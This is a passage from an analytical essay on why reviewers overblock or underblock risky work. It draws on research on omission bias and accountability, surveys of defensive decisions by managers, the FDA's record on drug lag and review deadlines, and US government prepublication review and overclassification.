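| Rule for releasing a paper | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs the reviewer's signature | Blocking | Blocking |
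| Release goes ahead unless the reviewer objects | Approving | Blocking |
| The reviewer must sign for either decision | Neither | Blocking |

Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants preferred to abandon the status quo when keeping it required action and abandoning it did not, as under the second rule. When both options required action, as under the third rule, participants showed no preference for the status quo, although later experiments did find one. The wording of an internal procedure could therefore change a reviewer's decisions even if the danger and the penalties stayed the same.

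People outside the organisation may not care about the procedure. To a journalist, the company acted by publishing the paper, even if the reviewer merely failed to object. Colleagues who know that papers are published unless a reviewer objects may see the objection as the action. What is usual may also matter. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss evidence that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. In an office that releases almost everything, blocking a paper is abnormal and needs explaining.

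Actions can bring extra credit as well as extra blame. In one of Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments, 62 students compared two investors who ended with the same profit or loss, one by switching shares and one by keeping them. When the other choice would have paid more, 68% thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better. When it would have paid less, a majority thought the one who had switched would feel better, although that difference could have been due to chance. A reviewer who blocks papers gets little of this extra credit, because correct blocks go unseen.

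Responsibility for other people may weaken omission bias. Scientific American reported on an online study in which 2,400 participants imagined choosing between a 10% chance of death from a flu and a 5% chance of death from a vaccine against it. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. A preliminary analysis of the literature by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also suggested that the bias may be weaker when the decision-maker is responsible for the person affected. A hazard reviewer's job is to protect strangers, so inaction may do little to excuse the reviewer from blame.

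### Having to answer for a decision

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) reports the experiment closest to hazard review. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were least willing to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for the decision. When the unreleased drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

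Tetlock and Boettger's drug-approval experiment is good evidence for overblocking, because having to answer for the decision made participants more cautious about the same benefits and risks. But approving the drug was an action that changed the status quo, and its victims were identifiable patients. Hazard review often lacks at least one of these features. The participants also had no colleague waiting to publish. Those who were accountable weighed the competing considerations more carefully than the others did, so their caution was not simply panic. Tetlock and Boettger are wary of calling such caution a bias, because whether a choice looks irrational can depend on the ethical or political framework used to judge it.

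People also behave differently depending on whether an employer judges them by their results (outcome accountability) or by how they reached the decision (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the experiments and finds, as an influential 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock did, that most favour judging the process. People who expect to explain their reasoning search for information more thoroughly, give more realistic probabilities and are less inclined to persist with a failing investment. One proposed reason is that they feel safe as long as they can defend their method, whereas people judged on results become too anxious to think flexibly.

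Under outcome accountability, a hazard reviewer would in practice answer for missed hazards and almost nothing else. Process accountability covers both decisions to clear a paper and decisions to hold it back. However, in three studies, *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not on complex ones, where they had to read the clues together. Hazard review looks more like the complex kind, because a method may be harmless alone and dangerous to someone who already has a particular dataset.

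Having to justify a judgement can also make it worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave people useful evidence mixed with irrelevant details and asked for predictions. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among people who expected to explain themselves. If reviewers did the same, irrelevant details in a paper could raise a very low estimate of danger. Even a small increase matters when the blocking threshold is only a few per cent.

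Some evidence favours holding people accountable for both process and results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on process alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on results alone. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, and hazard reviewers often do not.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants in these experiments usually did not know which methods their evaluator would approve of, so thinking broadly was safest. Employees normally do know, so they can follow the approved routine without much thought. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model that similarly predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have not already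 committed themselves, will take whatever position that audience finds acceptable. A reviewer whose manager is known to dislike bad press could satisfy process accountability by writing a careful justification for every block.

*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept rather than the most accurate information. A hazard reviewer might answer to the authors, the lawyers or the communications team, who would push the decision in different directions.

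### Defensive decisions at work

A student who rates a stranger's surgery in a vignette risks nothing by being wrong. Hazard reviewers know the authors, make many decisions over several years, and may lose a promotion or a job over a single decision. Those stakes could make them avoid blame much more than vignette participants do, while training could make them better at judging risks on their merits. Vignettes also give exact probabilities, which reviewers never have. Surveys of people at work come closer to the reviewer's position, but they depend on what people are willing to admit.

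Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"). They called a decision defensive if the manager knew which option was best for the organisation but chose another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half had been defensive.

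These figures may be too low. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and senior staff passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, so any who expected embarrassing answers could have held it back. Managers reported more defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. But both answers came from the same questionnaire, and a manager unhappy with the team might have exaggerated both.

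People can protect themselves from blame by acting as well as by doing nothing. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 93% of American doctors said they practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans, antibiotics or surgery. Omission bias would not predict this. Defensive choices can also be incautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a manager who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying. A reviewer could likewise approve a worrying jailbreak paper because three competitors had published similar ones, and later point to industry practice. The same reviewer might demand cuts to a harmless paper on an unfamiliar subject because no precedent would protect them.

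A later experiment gives better evidence that the workplace causes such choices. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, presented scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined low psychological safety, meaning that people feared punishment or embarrassment for admitting mistakes, with a leader who did not seem authentic. An authentic leader made up for low safety but brought no further improvement where people already felt safe. The researchers' first estimate of the opportunities lost through defensive decisions was 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. The participants were working managers rather than students, but their choices were hypothetical.

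## Drug regulators: the argument from delayed medicines and its tests

For decades, drug regulators have risked the same two errors as hazard reviewers, and they have left records that outsiders can check. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is safe and effective. Approving a drug that goes on to injure or kill people is equivalent to missing a hazard, and refusing or delaying one that would have done more good than harm is equivalent to a wrongful block.

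Many writers call these errors Type I and Type II, but they disagree on which is which. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, use "Type II" for the approval of an unsafe drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web page by critics of the agency, uses "type 1" for the same mistake.

### The invisible graveyard

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find any case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, and concluded that Congress was putting intense pressure on the agency to refuse drugs.

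According to an FDA oral history, John Nestor and several other FDA reviewers complained at a Senate hearing in August 1974 that they were being pushed to approve drugs they thought unproven or unsafe. The U.S. Senate (1974) record lists Schmidt among the witnesses. The hearing supports his point that Congress investigated approvals, but it also suggests that managers or drug companies were pressing reviewers to approve drugs.

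Schmidt's complaint has become part of a broader argument about which victims are visible. If a new drug kills a child, reporters can interview the parents, and the officials who approved it are blamed. If a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents may never learn that the drug exists. The economist Alex Tabarrok and other critics describe such patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that a bad approval tends to get corrected, because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and a new review, whereas nobody notices the effects of a bad refusal.

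Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, describes an example in a Hoover Institution essay. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to approve human insulin made by gene splicing after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. When the supervisor went on holiday, Miller persuaded the next manager up, who was willing to take the risk, to sign instead.

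Viscusi and Zeckhauser heard something similar when they ran a training course for FDA officials in the early 1980s. When they asked why the officials did not want to base decisions on estimates of uncertain risks, the most common answer was that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for that use.

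Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe the resulting bias with a simple model. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i and lowers it by r through side effects. A patient who simply wants to live should take it whenever i is greater than r. A regulator who counts each death caused by a drug as k times as bad as a death from the disease will approve it only when i is greater than k × r. If k is 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% is exactly at the approval threshold, although it cuts deaths by five percentage points.

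A regulator can also go wrong by testing safety and effectiveness separately. A drug that kills 4% of patients might fail a safety test before anyone asks how many it saves. When Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, her doctors disliked bone marrow transplants because 4% of patients died from the procedure. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that a transplant would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that the FDA works rather like those doctors, but they admit that outsiders cannot easily observe how it weighs safety against effectiveness.

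Their best evidence that people expect blame comes from Viscusi, who asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two otherwise identical drugs. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug would probably kill fewer people, 57% of the judges chose the old one. Most of them explained that a known risk would bring less legal liability. FDA reviewers do not face lawsuits against a company, but the judges' answers are still an example of people choosing an option because they expect it to be easier to defend, even though it is probably less safe.

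### Estimating drug lag and lives lost

Drug lag is the delay between when a useful medicine is ready, or available somewhere, and when a given regulator approves it. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare approval dates across countries. Britain approved the heart drug propranolol before the United States did, and at least 29 countries approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the FDA did in 2002. But these gaps are not always the regulator's fault, because a company may apply later in one country than in another.

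Another approach is to estimate how many drugs never reached the market. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Previously, a company could sell a drug unless the FDA objected in time, but under the new law the agency had to actively approve it. If reviewers have omission bias, this change would make them more cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the law in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used trends in the size of the market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and his estimate remained close to 40 a year. He concluded that the law had harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

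This conclusion assumes that the law caused the whole fall. Thalidomide also made doctors and companies more careful, and researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested the assumption in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law may have made the decline about twice as steep, but much of it would probably have happened anyway. Britain also tightened its drug safety checks then, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what would have happened without regulation.

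Estimating how many deaths a delay caused requires several more assumptions. Suppose a drug cuts patients' yearly risk of death by one percentage point, 200,000 people could benefit from it, and the regulator approves it two years late. If everyone eligible would have taken it, the delay caused 4,000 deaths. If only a tenth would have taken it, because doctors are slow to adopt new drugs, the delay caused 400.

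The estimated benefit of a delayed drug may also be wrong. William Wardell, the clinical pharmacologist who did most to publicise drug lag in the 1970s, estimated that the heart drug practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was already on sale in Britain, where it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker took it off general sale in the mid-1970s. The delay had denied American patients the drug's benefits but had also spared them these harms.

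Delayed drugs may also be riskier than average. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite Mary Olson's study of 381 new drugs, which found that drugs first approved abroad caused more adverse reactions in the United States than drugs first approved by the FDA. They suspect that companies launch their more doubtful drugs abroad. If so, an estimate that assumes every delayed drug has the average benefit will overstate the loss from delay.

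A fair estimate must also subtract the people a slower regulator protects. In a 1985 article, Dale Gieringer estimated that American delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, and that having stricter rules than other countries saved between 5,000 and 10,000 lives. Even the lowest figure for deaths is greater than the highest figure for lives saved, but the estimate of deaths varies almost sixfold. Deaths from delay do not prove that a regulator is biased, because any review long enough to catch bad drugs will hold up some good ones. To show overblocking, we need to know how strict the regulator should have been.

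### How strict should a regulator be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, try to answer this question disease by disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title sets out the method in detail.

A clinical trial typically gives the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another. A useless drug can look effective by luck, so by convention researchers set a pass mark that such a drug has only a 2.5% chance of reaching. The trial is usually large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo say these conventions came from industries such as manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a good cancer drug.

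Montazerhodjat and Lo replace the conventions with a calculation of harm. If a regulator approves a useless drug, each patient who takes it suffers harm c1 from its side effects. If a regulator refuses an effective drug, each patient suffers harm c2 from the disease. Both range from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set c1 at 0.07 for all drugs, using national figures on harm from medical treatment. They calculate c2 for each disease by adding its yearly deaths to the years of healthy life that its sufferers lose to disability, then dividing the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

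The trial has costs of its own. Some volunteers may take a useless drug, and each additional volunteer makes everyone else wait longer for an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs work, and then calculate the trial size and pass mark that together give the lowest expected harm. For any given size of trial, the best pass mark follows the same rule as a hazard reviewer's blocking threshold. The regulator should refuse a drug when:

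probability that the drug is useless > c2 / (c1 + c2)

For pancreatic cancer this threshold is 0.71/0.78, or 91%, so the regulator should approve a drug that has even a 10% chance of working. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%. The table shows the resulting chance of approving a useless drug for eight of the 25 diseases studied.

| Disease | Cost of leaving it untreated (c2) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each group |
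|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% significance threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for diabetes, chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues give optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

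The result for pancreatic cancer is hard to overturn. If only one drug in five worked, instead of half, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug would fall from 28% to about 14% in a trial of the same size. For the optimal chance to be 2.5%, the side effects would have to be about 49 times as bad as Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, which is worse than killing every patient.

The claim that standards are too lax for milder diseases is weaker. In the prostate cancer trial, a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug would be about right if the harm from side effects were 0.02 instead of 0.07, and many drugs may have side effects that mild. The FDA has also usually required at least two successful trials, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser note. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing each trial would have about a 0.06% chance of passing both, far below the 1.2% in the table. Requiring two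 trials would also reject more of the drugs that work. If an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing each trial, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

For deadly diseases, then, the usual standard looks like clear overblocking. But the calculation does not show that fear of blame is the cause. Regulators apply the same standard to drugs for diseases of very different severity, which they could have done out of habit even if nobody had ever criticised an approval.

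### When the victims of delay organise

The argument about invisible victims is weaker when patients know what they are waiting for. By the late 1980s many people with AIDS were following drug trials closely and knew which drugs the FDA had not yet approved. On 11 October 1988, activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA". Two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Miller, writing for the Hoover Institution, treats AIDS groups as an exception because they publicised delays and made officials fear a "thrashing on the evening news" for being slow.

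Activism of this kind may not lead to the right decisions. A few years after the reforms, one AIDS advocate said "We have arrived in hell", because patients were getting toxic drugs without good evidence that they worked. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) quotes the remark as a sign that faster approval can hurt the people who demanded it.

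The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who led that study, has looked for the same effect in other diseases. In a 2002 analysis of FDA review times, he found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease had received more media coverage and when the richest group representing its patients had more money. In his 2010 book on the FDA, he argues that the agency protects its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, companies and patients. Those audiences want different things, so protecting its reputation can make the agency slower with one drug and faster with another.

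If Carpenter is right, officials respond to blame, but this does not always bias them against approval. Drugs for well-organised patients may be approved too easily while equally good drugs for other patients are delayed. The right standard depends on how much harm each error would do, which can be great even when a disease has no rich charity.

Campaigns for earlier access to drugs can fail even when they have an identifiable victim of delay. Abigail Burroughs's family could not get her the drug Erbitux for her head and neck cancer before it was approved. A campaign in her name later went to court, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that patients had no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

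The FDA is also not consistently stricter than the European Medicines Agency. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* cites research by Tafuri and colleagues in which the FDA was more willing than the European agency to accept the uncertainty of trials with no comparison group. Both agencies face the danger of another thalidomide, so that danger alone cannot explain the difference.

The FDA's caution also has limits. Once it has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others. In a national survey of prescribing, US doctors mentioned about 150 million such uses in 2001, and 73% of these had little or no scientific support. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the agency mostly ignores such prescribing. We would expect this of officials who fear blame only for decisions they have signed, but it may not be a choice, because the law gives the FDA little power over how doctors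 prescribe.

### Review deadlines after 1992

In 1992 Congress made late reviews a new kind of visible failure for the FDA. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency promised to finish 90% of them within six months for priority drugs, which offer a major advance, and within 12 months for standard drugs. The standard deadline was cut to 10 months after 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

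Between 1993 and 2003, the median time to approval fell from 22 months to about 12 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about six for priority drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, citing Olson, report that the share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28% before the act to 50% after 1997. By 2012 another group of researchers found no clear lag behind other countries on average. Some of the improvement probably came from extra staff rather than greater risk-taking, because the FDA's drug centre more than doubled its workforce between 1981 and 2005.

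Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. They therefore expect the agency to hurry near the deadline, and their analysis of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 supports this. After the act, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its chances fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the act.

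It is much less certain whether hurrying made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having such problems if the FDA later put its strongest warning on the label or the drug left the market for safety reasons.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

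Carpenter then corrected the data. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had later safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could change the result considerably. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, far from the vast majority that the official described. The two sides evidently disagreed about which drugs had been approved near a deadline and which had later proved unsafe.

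The later study by Carpenter and colleagues used 337 drugs and found a stronger link. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers adjusted for the disease each drug treated and how new the drug was, and also compared similar drugs directly.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli reanalysed the data after correcting what they called clear errors and adding explanations that the study had omitted. They found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

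Drugs without serious problems can be approved early, so those that remain near the deadline may have been riskier from the start, which is a reason to doubt a simple causal explanation. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which may have been even more difficult. Carpenter and colleagues also studied only approvals. An official who is short of time can meet a deadline by refusing a drug and asking the company to do more work, so deadlines could also have caused wrongful blocks that nobody counted.

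The evidence on timing is strong, but the safety evidence remains disputed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that the proportion of approved drugs withdrawn from sale did not rise when reviews became faster in the 1990s. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the reforms as a whole may have prevented more deaths than they caused, even if approvals just before a deadline were less safe.

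### The FDA up to 2026

The FDA's recent decisions do not fit the view that it fears only bad approvals. In June 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although almost all of its outside advisers had judged the evidence inadequate. The maker announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. In June 2024 a senior official, Peter Marks, overruled FDA reviewers to widen the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne. After patients died of liver failure in 2025, the agency asked the company to stop all shipments, and ten days later let them resume for patients who could still walk. Families had campaigned for the treatment throughout, so both the people who wanted it and the patients who died were visible to officials.

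The agency has also made its refusals easier to see. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters telling companies why it would not yet approve a drug. Outsiders had often had to rely on the company's account, but doctors and patients can now use the letters to judge whether a refusal was reasonable. The first batch covered only drugs that the agency had since approved.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of two. This moves the agency closer to the standard that Isakov and colleagues examined and makes their warning about milder diseases more relevant.

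The FDA also issued draft guidance in 2026 on Bayesian methods, which combine new trial results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* calls the guidance a landmark but says it gives too little practical detail on choosing doses. Such methods could give the FDA the probability it needs for a calculation like Montazerhodjat and Lo's, but the agency would still have to decide separately how bad each error is.

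### What carries over to publication review

The record of drug regulation supports the idea that reviewers try to avoid the failures other people can see. Officials worried about another disaster like thalidomide, hurried to meet deadlines and moved faster after AIDS protests. Hazard reviewers could do the same. If an organisation promises its researchers a decision within two weeks, a late decision becomes a visible failure, and a reviewer who runs out of time may approve a paper without understanding it or refuse it without good reason.

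But a delayed drug leaves evidence that a withheld paper does not. Patients can see it working in another country, and a trial compares people who took it with people who did not. This evidence can show that a refusal was right as well as that it was wrong. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, received a presidential award in 1962 because births in Europe had shown that the drug caused birth defects. A hazard reviewer who blocks a dangerous paper can rarely point to similar evidence that the decision was right.

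People who would have benefited from a withheld paper also cannot protest as the AIDS activists did, so outside criticism of wrongful blocks should be rarer in publication review than in drug regulation. That alone would make hazard reviewers more cautious than drug regulators, but missed hazards may also be harder to notice. An injured patient usually knows which drug they took, while a fraud victim is unlikely to know which paper the fraudster read. We cannot tell from the FDA's history which of these differences matters more.

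The right level of caution is also harder to calculate for a dangerous paper than for a drug. A drug can help or harm the patients who take it, so Isakov and colleagues can base the standard on how ill those patients are. With a dangerous paper, the benefits may go to other researchers while the harm falls on strangers. A reviewer also can't run a trial to find out how many criminals would use a jailbreak program.

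The largest difference is that a regulator can withdraw its approval. The United States withdrew 16 of the 548 new drugs it approved between 1975 and 1999, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a regulator that almost never withdraws a drug is probably too strict. They show why with a choice between two treatments over two periods. The old treatment has a 50% chance of keeping the patient healthy in each period. The new one has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A patient who starts with the new treatment, and returns to the old one if it fails, can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with exactly 1 from the old treatment.

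That advantage exists only because the patient can switch. A patient who had to continue with the new treatment could expect 1 healthy period, the same as with the old one. Since nobody can recall a published paper, a hazard reviewer should be more willing than a drug regulator to hold back uncertain work, at least when waiting is likely to reveal how dangerous the work is and the delay would not do too much harm.

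## Government secrecy reviewers: the record of overblocking

In the United States, people who have had access to classified information must submit what they write about secret matters to their agency before publishing it, usually for the rest of their lives, and the agency can demand cuts. This procedure, called prepublication review, is the closest documented parallel to hazard review. An official reads a draft, considers how an enemy could use it, and risks blame if something dangerous gets out. Neither the official nor a hazard reviewer can withdraw an approval after publication, as a drug regulator can.

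### How an agency reviews a manuscript

According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, prepublication review began in the 1950s with a few CIA officials. The agency set up a Publications Review Board in 1976, and by 2015 the board was reviewing 184,000 pages a year, or roughly 740 every working day. In *Reviewing the Work of CIA Authors*, former board chairman John Hedley (1998) mentions memoirs, letters to newspapers, film scripts and a cookbook of recipes that officers and their spouses had collected around the world.

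A later chairman explained the steps in an article on the CIA's website, which Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation* reproduces. The staff work out which parts of the CIA a draft concerns and whether other agencies have a stake in it, ask those agencies for their views, and do their own research into what is classified. The lead reviewer then combines the answers and tells the author what to remove. Small changes are often enough. Hedley gives the example of writing "the office" instead of "the CIA station".

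An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court. One who publishes without permission can lose the profits, even if the book contains no secrets. Hedley says that reviewers may not refuse permission solely because a passage is embarrassing, critical or wrong, although the CIA applies a stricter standard to current employees.

Unlike hazard reviewers, who have to estimate how likely misuse is, secrecy reviewers mostly check a draft against earlier decisions by other officials about what is secret. This makes their mistakes easier to find, because an author can point to a newspaper or an official history that already contains the deleted fact. It also means that a reviewer who follows the rules will cut too much if those officials have classified too much.

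### Which mistakes officials pay for

Nearly everyone who has studied American classification thinks officials classify too much. Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, collect estimates from people who worked inside the system. One of President Reagan's national security officials thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, while a senior Defense Department official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. These figures are guesses and far apart, but some individual cases are hard to defend. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until 1958, even though the report included an article from a museum magazine.

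Official inquiries have blamed overclassification on incentives since the 1950s. In 1956 a Defense Department committee found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for protecting too much. A congressional subcommittee reached the same conclusion two years later. Presidents have since added penalties for overclassification, including dismissal, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any official had ever lost a job or the power to classify for it.

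Colleagues rarely object either. In fiscal year 2010, officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions, and people with access to the documents formally challenged 722. If only one decision in ten was unjustified, there was about one challenge for every 10,700 unjustified decisions. Some agencies had no procedure for making a challenge, and staff at others did not know they could make one.

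In *Secrecy's End*, the law professor Oona Hathaway describes choosing a level of secrecy for every memo and email she began while working at the Pentagon in 2014 and 2015, usually in a split second. She knew of nobody in the offices she worked with who had been in trouble for choosing too high a level, but choosing one too low could damage a career, and possibly the country. The rules also raised levels, because one sentence from a Top Secret document could make a whole memo Top Secret.

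Hathaway mentions that officials feel considerable pressure to classify less when they need to work with people who have no security clearance. She gives no figures, but this exception fits the theory that incentives matter, since excessive secrecy in those jobs inconveniences people the officials have to deal with.

A scandal can also make reviewers more cautious about unrelated work. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy accidentally released information about the American nuclear programme. John Powers, an official at the office that oversees classification, told Hathaway that agencies then became "a lot more conservative" about releasing old records, including those unrelated to nuclear weapons. Fear of blame was probably only part of the reason. Congress responded to the accident by requiring slow, page-by-page checks, which would have reduced releases even if reviewers had been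 no more cautious than before.

Officials also overclassify for reasons unrelated to blame. Goitein and Shapiro report that some use a secret stamp to get a busy superior's attention, and that one general said he read only papers marked Top Secret. Others want to exclude rivals or hide misconduct. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Punishing leaks less severely would do little to change these practices.

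Most of this evidence concerns officials who classify documents, not those who review manuscripts. The evidence on reviewers is mainly the opinions of people who have dealt with them. Hathaway and another former national security official, Jack Goldsmith, argue in Just Security's *The Scope of the Prepublication Review Problem* that the government's incentives are skewed towards withholding too much. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who runs National Security Counselors, told Federal News Network: "There's a great incentive to over redact. There's no disincentive to over redact."

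McClanahan slightly overstates the point. Hedley says his board had to weigh the risk of going to court, where it could lose and would draw attention to the passage it wanted to hide. He writes that reviewers sometimes have to give in. But they face this risk only when the author is willing to sue.

This may explain why the pattern differs from Prendergast's model, in which the threat of complaints makes officials too lenient. Authors complain about prepublication review too, but reviewers seem to face little penalty when their cuts are reversed on appeal. Complaints prevent needless refusals only if someone with power over the reviewer acts on them.

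### What successful appeals measure

Some authors have won back most of what reviewers removed. The historian Richard Immerman, who worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2007 to 2009, submitted a short history of the CIA in January 2013. Reviewers took six months and demanded cuts, including, he said, facts that government agencies had already published. Immerman appealed, and Judge Niemeyer recounts in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021) that the published book included roughly 80% of the material the agencies had first removed. That figure comes from Immerman's own complaint, and the courts dismissed the lawsuit without testing the figure.

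In The Foreign Service Journal (2014), the diplomat Yaniv Barzilai writes that his manuscript came back from review with hundreds of cuts. He appealed every cut, listing public sources for the information. The CIA withdrew practically all of its objections, but the Defense Department rejected his appeal, even though it had removed a map that appeared in one of its own published histories. The review was supposed to take no more than 30 days, and the whole process took a year. If Barzilai is right about his sources, the Defense Department's low reversal rate on his book reflects a poor appeals process rather than accurate reviewers.

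Requests to declassify government documents provide a larger set of cases. Goitein and Shapiro report that when members of the public ask an agency to reconsider particular records, the agency decides 92% of the time that at least some of them don't need to stay secret.

That figure does not show how often the original decision was wrong. Secrets lose their importance with age, so an agency can rightly release a document that an official rightly classified 30 years earlier. Including partial releases raises the figure further, since releasing one harmless document among many could count as a partial release.

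The larger difficulty is that authors choose which cuts to appeal. Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 cuts, and authors appeal against 60 of them at each agency:

| | Careful agency | Overcautious agency |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cuts | 100 | 600 |
| Needless cuts that authors appeal and win | 50 | 50 |
| Justified cuts that authors appeal and lose | 10 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 83% | 83% |

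Both agencies lose 83% of appeals, although one makes six times as many needless cuts as the other. If every successful appeal was correctly decided, the appeals prove only that at least 50 of the 1,000 cuts, or 5%, were needless. Authors tend to appeal when they have good evidence, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. But many authors with good evidence never appeal, which hides errors.

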